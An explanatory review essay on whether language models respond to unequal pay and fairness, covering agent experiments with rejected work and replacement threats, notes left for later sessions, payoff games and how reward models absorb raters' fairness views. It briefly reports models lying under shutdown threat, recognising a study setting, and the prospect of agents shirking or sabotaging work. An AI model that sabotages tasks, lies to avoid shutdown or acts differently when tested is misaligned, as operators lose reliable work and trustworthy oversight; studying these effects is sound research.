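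- Pay. After the task, the model learned how the team's credits were divided. The division was equal, based on performance, decided by a coin flip, or skewed towards a human-operated system.
- Tone. The manager was either respectful or curt.
- Threat. Half the models learned that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

Each model then rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7. Models whose work the manager kept rejecting rated the system as less legitimate, and the largest change was in their support for radically restructuring society. The shift was 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or about 0.1 to 0.3 points. In Claude it was 0.6 standard deviations, which sounds larger because a model's answers to the same survey vary little. Claude also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini didn't.

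Pay, tone and the threat of replacement made no large difference to the models' attitudes, even when a coin flip had decided the pay. Each way of dividing the credits got about 920 sessions, enough to detect an average difference of about 0.13 standard deviations four times out of five, so the result is fairly informative about these three models in this scenario. But among university employees, only the low-paid reacted to seeing their colleagues' salaries, and Hall and colleagues don't specify in their written account how often Worker C was among those who got less.

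It is also unclear which part of the workload mattered. The models only revised one summary several times, although Gizmodo's *Even AI Agents Have Noticed the Proletarians Have Nothing to Lose* (2026) described them grinding through boring tasks "for hours on end". Those sessions had more text, more rejections and less explanation than the others, and any of these differences could have shifted the answers. Rejecting the work just as often but giving a reason each time would show whether the missing explanation was the cause.

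### Notes to later sessions

A language model normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, so developers often have agents save notes for later sessions. In a follow-up with 320 sessions, Hall and colleagues asked models to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves. The models rarely mentioned politics in these notes but almost always discussed the working conditions.

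New sessions then received these notes and did the light version of the work. On average, the sessions with notes from the heavy version expressed more radical attitudes, even though their own work had not been repeatedly rejected. Hall and colleagues call this result preliminary because the follow-up was small.

The notes changed only what the later models read, so any text about an arbitrary manager might have had the same effect. A similar note about somebody else's job would be a useful control. The notes don't necessarily encourage bad work. In one note, Gemini warned its successor about systems that enforce rules arbitrarily, then advised it to "simply execute the task as given".

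### Why the survey says little about effort

The models learned their pay only after they had finished the work, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether unequal pay changed how they worked. Employees who dislike their pay can slow down or stay home, but Worker C could only fill in a survey. In tests of envy, models' self-ratings didn't match their choices, so a survey answer is weak evidence of how a model would act.

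Hall and colleagues describe the models as role-playing. A model trained on many accounts of tedious jobs may adopt the views of someone who has one. Some of the models' writing also showed that they had recognized the setting as a study. Hall and colleagues think such a role could still lead an agent to shirk or sabotage its work. This is plausible, but they left it for future research.

### Promising a model money

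The idea that a model might respond to pay spread in late 2023, when a social media post claimed that offering a tip produced better answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested this claim with tips from $1 to $1,000.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, ran a newer test on 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They gave each model eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and solving a small sudoku, and repeated each task 20 times per prompt. Accuracy averaged 68.6 percent when the prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer and 68.1 percent when it said there was no pay. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6 percent with or without the promise of pay.

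With 3,680 attempts per prompt, an average gain of more than two or three percentage points is unlikely. (Some of the p-values in the paper are above 1, which is impossible, but the raw accuracies support the same conclusion.)

However, effort could make little difference on these tasks. The models got every addition right and scored at least 90 percent on three other tasks. They solved only 25 percent of the sudokus and counted the zeros correctly 27 percent of the time, probably because they lacked ability rather than motivation.

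A language model can write more or less before it answers. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, agents told to be brief used fewer tokens and got more answers wrong. Belotti and colleagues' conclusion that models have no effort to adjust, because every query triggers a fixed computation, therefore seems too strong. They set reasoning to "high" where it was adjustable and capped each response at 2,048 tokens, so the models had little room to work harder for the bonus. A promise of money could still affect effort on longer jobs, such as whether a programming agent runs one more test.

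Stated consequences can certainly change what a model chooses to do, as the threat of shutdown did in *Lying to Win*.

### Paying to help a partner

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested stated payoffs in a game based on Holmström's theory of teams. Each agent has several options, one of which is unsafe, and only its partner can find out which. The partner can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pay a fee k to reveal the unsafe option. Revealing it lets the team succeed.

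In one version, scripts controlled everyone except the model being tested, and team success was worth 1 in total, of which the model got a share s. Helping therefore earned it s − k, compared with 0.35 for answering the question, so a model that cared only about its own payoff would help if

s > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, the agent needs a share of at least 0.45 to avoid losing by helping. At a share of 0.40, it would lose 0.05, although the team would gain 0.55.

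The table gives the percentage of decisions in which three models helped, depending on how much they would lose or gain by it.

| Model | Loses 0.05 | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |

These models are much more sensitive to payoffs than GPT-4o was in Lu and colleagues' tests, where it cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. So language models can respond sharply to a stated payoff when it makes one of two actions worth more. This is consistent with Belotti and colleagues' result, because paying the fee takes a model no more work than answering the question.

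Other models helped even when doing so lowered their own payoff. Fable 5 helped in 97.9 percent of these decisions, although it always identified the better-paid action correctly when asked. Opus helped in 46.3 percent. It helped only 14.8 percent of the time when the loss was 0.05, so it must have helped more often when the loss was larger. A fixed trade-off between its own payoff and its partner's would hardly produce that pattern. The models' written explanations sometimes mentioned the loss but gave priority to the partner's safety.

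Fable's generosity didn't carry over to the full game, where the agents also had to pass on warnings and act on them. In that game, Fable helped in 55.6 percent of cases when helping was free and in 5.6 percent when helping carried a fee of 0.15. Abels and colleagues found a similar drop in generosity when models moved from choice tests to games.

Malenfant's game comes close to testing unequal pay, because a smaller share for the model means a larger one for its partner. But it can't separate envy from self-interest, since the model's own payoff changes too. No published study appears to have varied only a colleague's pay, as Breza and colleagues did with factory workers, and then measured a language model's work.

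### Simulated people who are treated unfairly

In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that agents responded strongly to unequal rewards, but these agents were playing people. The researchers gave each of 104 agents an age, income, personality and other traits. The agents then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to do things like volunteer, donate and recycle.

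When some agents got recognition or benefits for these acts and others got none, willingness to perform them fell by 25 to 32 percent in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3. When the same act burdened some agents more than others, willingness fell by 19 to 23 percent. The effect also spread in a simulated social network, where a fifth of the agents started with an unfair burden and most agents reported unfairness after 10 of the 30 rounds.

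These figures are the models' predictions of what people would say. An agent that rates its willingness to volunteer as 3 instead of 5 hasn't worked any less, and its answer doesn't affect the model behind it. Zhou and colleagues also had no human data to compare with in this part of the study, so the size of the drop may not be realistic. In an earlier part, 54 people responded strongly to economic incentives, while most of the models responded inconsistently.

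The contrast with Worker C suggests that the role in the prompt may matter. Unfair rewards had a large effect on models playing people with jobs and incomes, but little effect on models told they were AI workers. The two studies differed in both their models and their questions, however, so the role is only one possible explanation.

### Rewards that train and payments that are only mentioned

A reward used in training changes a model's parameters whether or not the model knows about it. A payment mentioned in a prompt is usually never made, and it is just more text for the model to read, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

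Learners that do receive rewards can behave much as contract theory predicts. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), an agent chooses which language model to use for a job and how much effort to buy from it, for instance in tokens. The principal can't see either choice, so it pays the agent a share of the output's value. A large enough share makes the agent switch to a different model. The principal and the agent both used bandit algorithms, which try different options and increasingly choose those that have earned the most reward, and their choices settled close to the theoretical prediction. The language models are tools the agent buys and receive no pay themselves.

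A reward can act very differently when it shapes the system, as in an experiment by Malenfant where models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions based on the scores those instructions had earned. The team success of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its rate of paying to help fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The unsafe option had always looked the most valuable, so the new instructions let the agents avoid it without help. Team success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A different method, which credited help only if it improved the result, kept both helping and success at 100 percent in all three cases.

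A lower training reward doesn't affect a model the way a lower wage affects an employee. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model with GRPO and gives one of them half as much reward for each right answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is also halved, so the advantages stay the same and that copy learns exactly as it would with the full reward. Under other methods, a cut may change how fast the model learns or how it weighs rewards against penalties, but the other copy's reward has no effect unless the developer includes it.

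Training could make a model respond to later promises of pay. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of w, every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.1 from the reward, and another 1,000 tokens raise the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points. The extra tokens increase the expected reward only if 0.05w is more than 0.1, which means w must be above 2. If the prompts state w truthfully during training, the model can learn to work longer when w is high, and it may keep doing so when a later user promises more. This training would still give it no reason to respond to a colleague's w, because its own reward never depended on what a colleague earned.

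### The employees' conditions applied to AI agents

The table applies the four conditions to a reinforcement learner during training, a deployed model that reads about its pay in a prompt, and an agent that keeps notes between tasks.

| Condition | Learner in training | Deployed model | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what others earn | Only if the developer supplies their rewards | If the prompt mentions it | If the prompt or its notes mention it |
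| The better-paid party is a comparable peer | The developer decides who counts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sees no good reason for the gap | Ignores reasons unless the reward reflects them | Can read a reason but rarely check it | Could check a reason against past records |
| Can do less or leave | Can do less, but training may correct it | Can do less and sometimes refuse | Can also choose other tasks if allowed |

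Pay is easier to keep secret from software than from employees. In GRPO, the model instance that writes an answer never sees how the other answers scored, and a deployed model gets information only from its prompt and tools. Secrecy is harder to maintain when an agent has memory. The notes in Hall and colleagues' follow-up contained many details about working conditions, and such notes could just as easily record what everyone earned.

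Nobody has established whom a language model treats as a peer. The bank experiment suggests that this matters a great deal for employees. For a model, the closest equivalent might be another copy of itself, a rival company's model or a person doing the same job. Araujo and Uhlig found that models bargain differently with people and with other AIs, so it could matter which of these a model compares itself with. For a reinforcement learner, the developer chooses which agents' rewards to compare.

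Employees mind a pay gap less when they can see a good reason for it, but a standard inequity-aversion term doesn't account for the reason. A deployed model can be told that a colleague earned more for better work, but it usually can't confirm this unless its records include its colleagues' past output.

The three cases differ most in the freedom to hold back effort. If a learner in training does less and its reward falls, the training algorithm pushes it back towards working. It will keep doing less only if the reward itself makes that worthwhile, as it did for Demir and colleagues' low earners, which stopped moving. A deployed model isn't corrected this way, so, like an employee on a flat wage, it can write a shorter answer or skip a check without consequence for itself.

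A deployed model can therefore meet all four conditions in principle. But unlike an employee, a model usually can't spend its pay. An agent that paid for its own computing time from an account would have a use for a higher wage, though nobody seems to have tested whether such an agent would work less when a colleague earned more.

### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers could start with the gift-exchange game, in which an employer chooses how much to pay and the employee then decides whether to put in extra effort. *Reciprocity in Gift-Exchange-Games* (2014) describes a version with one employer and two employees, so pay can be unequal. If all the players are selfish and play only once, nobody gives anything extra. But "effort" in this version is money the employee gives up. To test the quality of a language model's work, researchers would need a real task on which more work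 produces better results, such as finding errors in a long report.

Researchers should tell the model what it and its colleague will earn before it starts, and keep the model's own pay the same while changing its colleague's. For example, the model could always earn 8 credits. Its colleague would earn 8 in one group, 12 without explanation in another, and 12 in a third where the model is shown that the colleague found 50 percent more errors. Graders who don't know which group a report came from would then judge its quality, and the researchers would count the tokens and checks the model used to produce it.

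An underpaid employee would probably do worse work in the second group than in the other two. A model that simply follows instructions would do equally well in all three. But a drop in the second group wouldn't be enough to show that the model was responding to its own treatment, because just reading about unfairness might affect its work. To check this, a fourth group could read about the same unexplained gap between two workers on another team. A fifth group, in which both workers earn 12, would show whether the model's own pay matters.

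Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 390 sessions per group. Detecting an effect of 0.05, the size that Gagnon and colleagues found when they pooled several studies of people, takes about 6,300. Both sample sizes are feasible with software, but the sessions should cover many wordings and models, since thousands of repetitions of one prompt are weak evidence about any other. To test memory, the researchers could pass each session's notes to a new agent on equal pay and check whether the new agent's reports miss more errors.

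## What reward models learn from people who care about fairness

A reward model, which scores another model's answers, can learn to score some ways of dividing things higher than others because the people who judged its training examples approved of those divisions. The reward model has no payoff or rank of its own, so its scores can't come from resentment of a peer who gets more.

### Participants and observers

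People can care about fairness as participants, whose own payoff is at stake, or as observers, who judge how others divide something. The envy and guilt weights describe participants, since they scale penalties for differences between the agent's own payoff and someone else's. An observer's preferences need a different description, such as a concern for the worst-off person or a rule that shares should be equal.

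*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) treats the equal split in the dictator game as a rule. A dictator who gives less than half feels psychological discomfort, which grows with the shortfall and with how much that person cares about following rules. A reward model could learn the rule from raters without comparing itself with anyone.

Experiments in which people divide things among other people are the best guide to what raters will approve. Findings about bargaining matter when a system infers a person's goals from how they bargain, and findings about unequal pay matter when raters feel underpaid.

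Approving of a fair division also costs a rater nothing, so raters may favour fairness more than they would with their own money. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) proposed to measure this difference by having 1,000 crowdworkers vote on rules for dividing bonuses, half of them for real money. The paper describes the design but reports no results.

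### From judgements to behaviour

Suppose raters compare two equally well-written answers about how two strangers should split a prize of 100, and 80 percent prefer 50–50 to 70–30. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. An 80 percent majority implies a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Suppose also that when neither split is equal, 60 percent of raters prefer the answer that wins the user 10 more. That implies a difference of about 0.41 for every 10. If the reward model simply adds the two effects, an equal split is worth as much to it as 34 of the user's money.

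A user asks the assistant to negotiate a division of 100, and the other side would accept 30. Before it is trained on the reward model's scores, the assistant proposes 70–30 in 70 percent of cases and 50–50 in the rest, so the user gets 64 on average. The reward model gives the 70–30 split 0.81 for the user's extra 20 and the 50–50 split 1.39 for being equal, a difference of 0.58 in favor of the equal split.

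Developers usually train the assistant to get high scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

Here, k sets how closely training follows the scores. With k = 5, the odds of an equal proposal rise about 18-fold, which raises its probability from 30 to 88 percent. The user's average falls from 64 to about 52, although nobody asked for fairness and no rater saw a negotiation. An assistant bargaining for its own points would lose them in the same way if the reward model treated them like the user's money.

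Training also exaggerates the raters' majority preference. A score difference of 0.58 means that 64 percent of raters would prefer the equal proposal in this negotiation, but the assistant makes that proposal 88 percent of the time, and would make it 99 percent of the time with k = 10. Users who agree with the other 36 percent of raters will therefore usually get the proposal that the majority prefers.

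The trained assistant might resemble an agent with a high guilt weight but would behave differently near an equal split. It gets the bonus only for exact equality, so a 51–49 split scores little better on fairness than a 70–30 one, whereas a guilt penalty would shrink steadily with the gap. The language models in Wu and colleagues' experiment showed a similar jump, punishing a 16–14 split much more than a 15–15 one.

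Fairness may benefit the user when the other side is a person. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, an experiment with 1,152 people, participants cooperated with fair agents as much as with other people, and less with selfish or unconditionally helpful agents. But both sides could gain by cooperating in those games, while in the negotiation above the other side would have accepted 30 anyway.

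### Evidence for each step

No published study appears to have tested reward models directly on how they score divisions of money. (*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* sounds like such a test, but *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) uses "fairness" to mean that scores are consistent across different types of training data.)

The closest evidence comes from Christian and colleagues, who had ten reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, and the scores depended on which one they used. Llama-based reward models ranked words about fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about care and loyalty. When the questions asked for the worst thing instead, the difference for fairness words was no longer statistically reliable.

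Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical judgements. Those built on Llama still favoured words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and friendship. Two companies could therefore hire the same raters and get reward models with different values if they started from different base models. But a reward model that gives the word "fairness" a high score may not give an equal split a high score.

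If raters seldom judge divisions of money, a reward model has to extrapolate from few relevant examples, and the starting model may matter even more. *Value Imprint* (2024) classified the values in several sets of human judgements and found that information seeking and knowledge were the most common, while prosocial values were underrepresented.

A researcher could test directly, and with little effort, how a reward model treats unequal splits by taking one answer, changing only the division it proposes, and recording the score for each version. Comparing scores for shares of 50, 51, 60 and 70 percent would show whether the penalty grows with the gap or appears as soon as the split is unequal. Varying whether the larger share goes to the user, the assistant or one of two strangers would show whether the score depends on who receives it.

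The best available comparison for the last step, from scores to behaviour, is indirect. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 language models and their earlier versions, from before any training to be a helpful assistant, predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. The earlier version predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, including 75 of 79 in bargaining. The later versions predicted better on one-shot games and choices between lotteries.

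Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training pushes models towards predicting behaviour people endorse rather than behaviour they show. That fits the example above, but it's weak evidence about fairness. In the one-shot games, the later versions' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means both players defect. A model can also predict that people will be fair without being fair itself. And the training usually combined imitation of written examples with preference judgements, so the results can't isolate the effect of the raters.

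### How models divide things among others

If language models directly learned raters' approval of equal shares, they should divide things equally when they have nothing at stake. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. They asked each model 100 times for the fairest answer to each of ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had given to people in 2007.

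In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. The table shows how much each person values each good.

| Person | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose three people get goods 1, 2 and 3 respectively, which they value at 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, which is equitable because the values are equal. It also satisfies the maximin rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. But it isn't envy-free, because the third person would rather have good 1, which they value at 50. Giving the money to the third person removes the envy but leaves values of 45, 40 and 50.

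Among people, 55.1 percent chose the equal outcome and 12.7 percent chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal outcome in 8 percent of its answers, Gemini in 2 percent, and the other two models never did. In a problem without money, 32.6 percent of people chose the only perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. Across the problems, the models more often gave envy-free answers or ones that wasted nothing. They gave maximin answers mainly when those answers were also envy-free.

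The models may have failed to find the equal outcome rather than rejected it. Their explanations often described giving out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, and contained arithmetic mistakes. When Hosseini and Khanna had the models choose from a list of possible divisions, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems. Claude picked it more than 70 percent of the time in most of them, but Gemini and Llama almost never picked it.

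Choosing from a list is closer to what a reward model does, which is to score answers that already exist. A reward model built on a model like GPT-4o might therefore favour equality much more than GPT-4o's own answers suggest. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues also warn against confusing a reward model's scores with a language model's values.

Hosseini and Khanna also compared two problems that had the same structure, except that the decision-maker was a recipient in one of them. People's answers didn't differ significantly between the two, but all four models' answers did. In further tests, the models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes sacrificed their own share. A model's offers in the dictator game therefore don't reliably predict how it would divide things among strangers.

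In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models by having each one assign a series of questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of unequal ability. They counted each question as a benefit to the model that received it, like an opportunity to work. They scored each of the 20 models by multiplying equality (one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality) by the number of correct answers per unit of cost.

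| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Recipients with the best record | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour productivity even when this leads to severe inequality. In support of this, all 20 models were less equal and more efficient than random choice. But none came close to the efficiency of the simple rule that favours the best performers, and random choice got a higher score than 15 of them. Much of the inequality therefore produced little extra output, which looks more like poor allocation than a firm commitment to efficiency.

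The benchmark is also weak evidence about fairness between people. The recipients were programs, and a model could reasonably treat a program as gaining nothing from being given another maths problem.

Both studies suggest that models haven't learned a general preference for equality from human judgements. The models may have learned that "50–50" is a good answer when two parties split a sum of money, which would explain their generosity in familiar games.

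### People who know they are teaching

Some systems learn from what people do rather than from which answers they prefer. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people behave differently when they know an AI will learn from their behavior. Participants in the ultimatum game accepted or rejected offers of a share of $10. Those who were told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than those who were told nothing about training.

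Participants might have refused unfair offers to get better ones from the AI later. To test this, a second experiment included a group who learned that only other people would meet the AI. This group refused unfair offers about as often as participants training it for themselves. However, refusing an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents, because participants received only 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

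The change in behaviour can outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept refusing unfair offers more often in a later session, even after learning that their choices would no longer train anything. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), people trained an AI that would respond to offers. They still refused low offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later.

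These results show that people's choices during training can overstate how much they normally dislike unfair offers, but they don't show why. In the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the participants may have followed their natural tendency to refuse, without thinking about the consequences.

### When a refusal looks like a dislike of money

A system that learns from behaviour also has to infer the goals behind it, a problem known as inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a program watches Ada play the ultimatum game for a sum of 10. She refuses 90 percent of offers of 2 and accepts 95 percent of offers of 5.

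If the program assumes that she cares only about her own payoff, it might model her chance of accepting x as

P(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(−vx))

where v is how much she values money relative to the randomness in her choices. The low offers alone give v ≈ −1.1, which means that she dislikes money. The equal offers alone give v ≈ 0.59. With equally many of both, the best compromise is about 0.22, which predicts that she accepts 61 percent of the low offers. The program would conclude that Ada cares little about money and chooses carelessly.

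Adding an envy weight, α, removes the contradiction. An offer of 2 leaves her 6 behind, so the program replaces vx with (2 − 6α)/λ for the low offer and 5/λ for the equal one, where λ is the amount of noise. Her choices then imply α ≈ 0.96 and λ ≈ 1.7. Two parameters can always fit two acceptance rates, so the program should check these values on new offers. The fitted values predict that she accepts 38 percent of offers of 3 and 77 percent of offers of 4.

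These data can't be used to estimate her guilt weight β, because she is never ahead. The program needs choices in which she can give up money to reduce her lead. With her payoff listed first, she prefers (5, 5) to (6, 2) if β is above 1/4, and (5, 5) to (8, 4) if it is above 3/4. If she chose the equal option only in the first case, β would be between 1/4 and 3/4.

*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024) shows the same problem with human learners. Participants decided whether to accept offers on behalf of a "Teacher" and learned which offers the Teacher considered unfair. One Teacher objected only to getting less than the other player, while another also objected to getting more. Both rejected offers that gave them less, so a participant who saw only those offers couldn't have told the two Teachers apart.

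Some other data would also help:

- Offers from a random device, which separate dislike of the gap from anger at the person who made the offer.
- Repeated choices, which show how much of the variation is noise.
- Beliefs about the other player, since fear of refusal can lead even a selfish person to offer half. Both of Lu and colleagues' retrained versions of GPT-4o, the selfish one and the moral one, always proposed equal splits in the ultimatum game.

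The shape of the utility function also affects the estimate of β. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) values money at ln(x + 1) instead of x. This lets the model predict gifts between nothing and half in the dictator game, so the size of a gift gives more information about β, but the estimate depends partly on whether the curve is right.

An accurate estimate of Ada's envy could still lead an assistant to do harm. With α = 0.96, her fitted utility rises if the assistant spends 1 unit of her money to destroy 3 of Ben's while he is well ahead. Her refusals show that she will give up money to avoid an unfair deal, which is a good reason for the assistant to turn down such deals for her, but not that she wants it to sabotage Ben. The developer therefore has to decide which of her inferred preferences the assistant should act on.

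### Whether raters' pay affects their judgements

Unequal or unfair pay could affect raters as it affects other workers. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites estimates that the median worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, earns about $2 an hour. It argues that poor pay makes it harder to produce good work, but doesn't test this.

No published experiment appears to have varied raters' pay, or their pay relative to other raters', and then measured which answers they preferred. The evidence comes from other online tasks:

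- Ye, You and Robert (2017), in *When Does More Money Work?*, studied 152 crowdworkers. Higher pay improved performance on a button-clicking task partly by making the pay seem fairer, but this didn't happen in a test of whether workers read the instructions carefully.
- Chen and Horton, in *A Field Experiment on the Behavioral Response to Wage Cuts*, found that online workers often quit when offered less than before. There was some evidence that those who got an unreasonable explanation did worse work afterwards.
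- *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a performance bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort, but both fell when the bonus was lower on a second task than on the first.

Judging answers is probably more like careful reading than clicking a button, so Ye and colleagues' results give little reason to expect a large effect. Raters may also know less about each other's pay than office workers do. d'Eon, Goh and colleagues (2019) point out that workers on collaborative tasks can often see each other's work, which makes equal pay seem unfair to the most skilled, but raters who work alone can't make that comparison.

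How raters are paid can matter even if nobody feels cheated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a group of about 30 regular raters, some hired through Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 percent of the group's comparisons in a given week, and the paper acknowledges that paying them per task encouraged quicker conversations.

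Careless raters and resentful ones would affect a reward model differently. In the earlier example, suppose carelessness makes 30 percent of the judgements random. The majority for equal splits falls from 80 to 71 percent, and the majority for getting the user 10 more falls from 60 to 57 percent. All the score differences shrink, but the model would still give up about 32 of the user's money for an equal split, compared with 34 before. If raters who feel underpaid instead become more sympathetic to equality, and 90 percent choose the equal split, that figure rises to about 54.

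To test whether feeling underpaid makes raters careless or changes which answers they prefer, researchers could give all raters the same pairs of answers and the same pay, but tell a random half that other raters earn more. If that half disagreed more on pairs with an obviously better answer, this would suggest carelessness. If they favoured equal splits more often, without making more mistakes on the obvious pairs, this would suggest that their own grievance had influenced their judgements.
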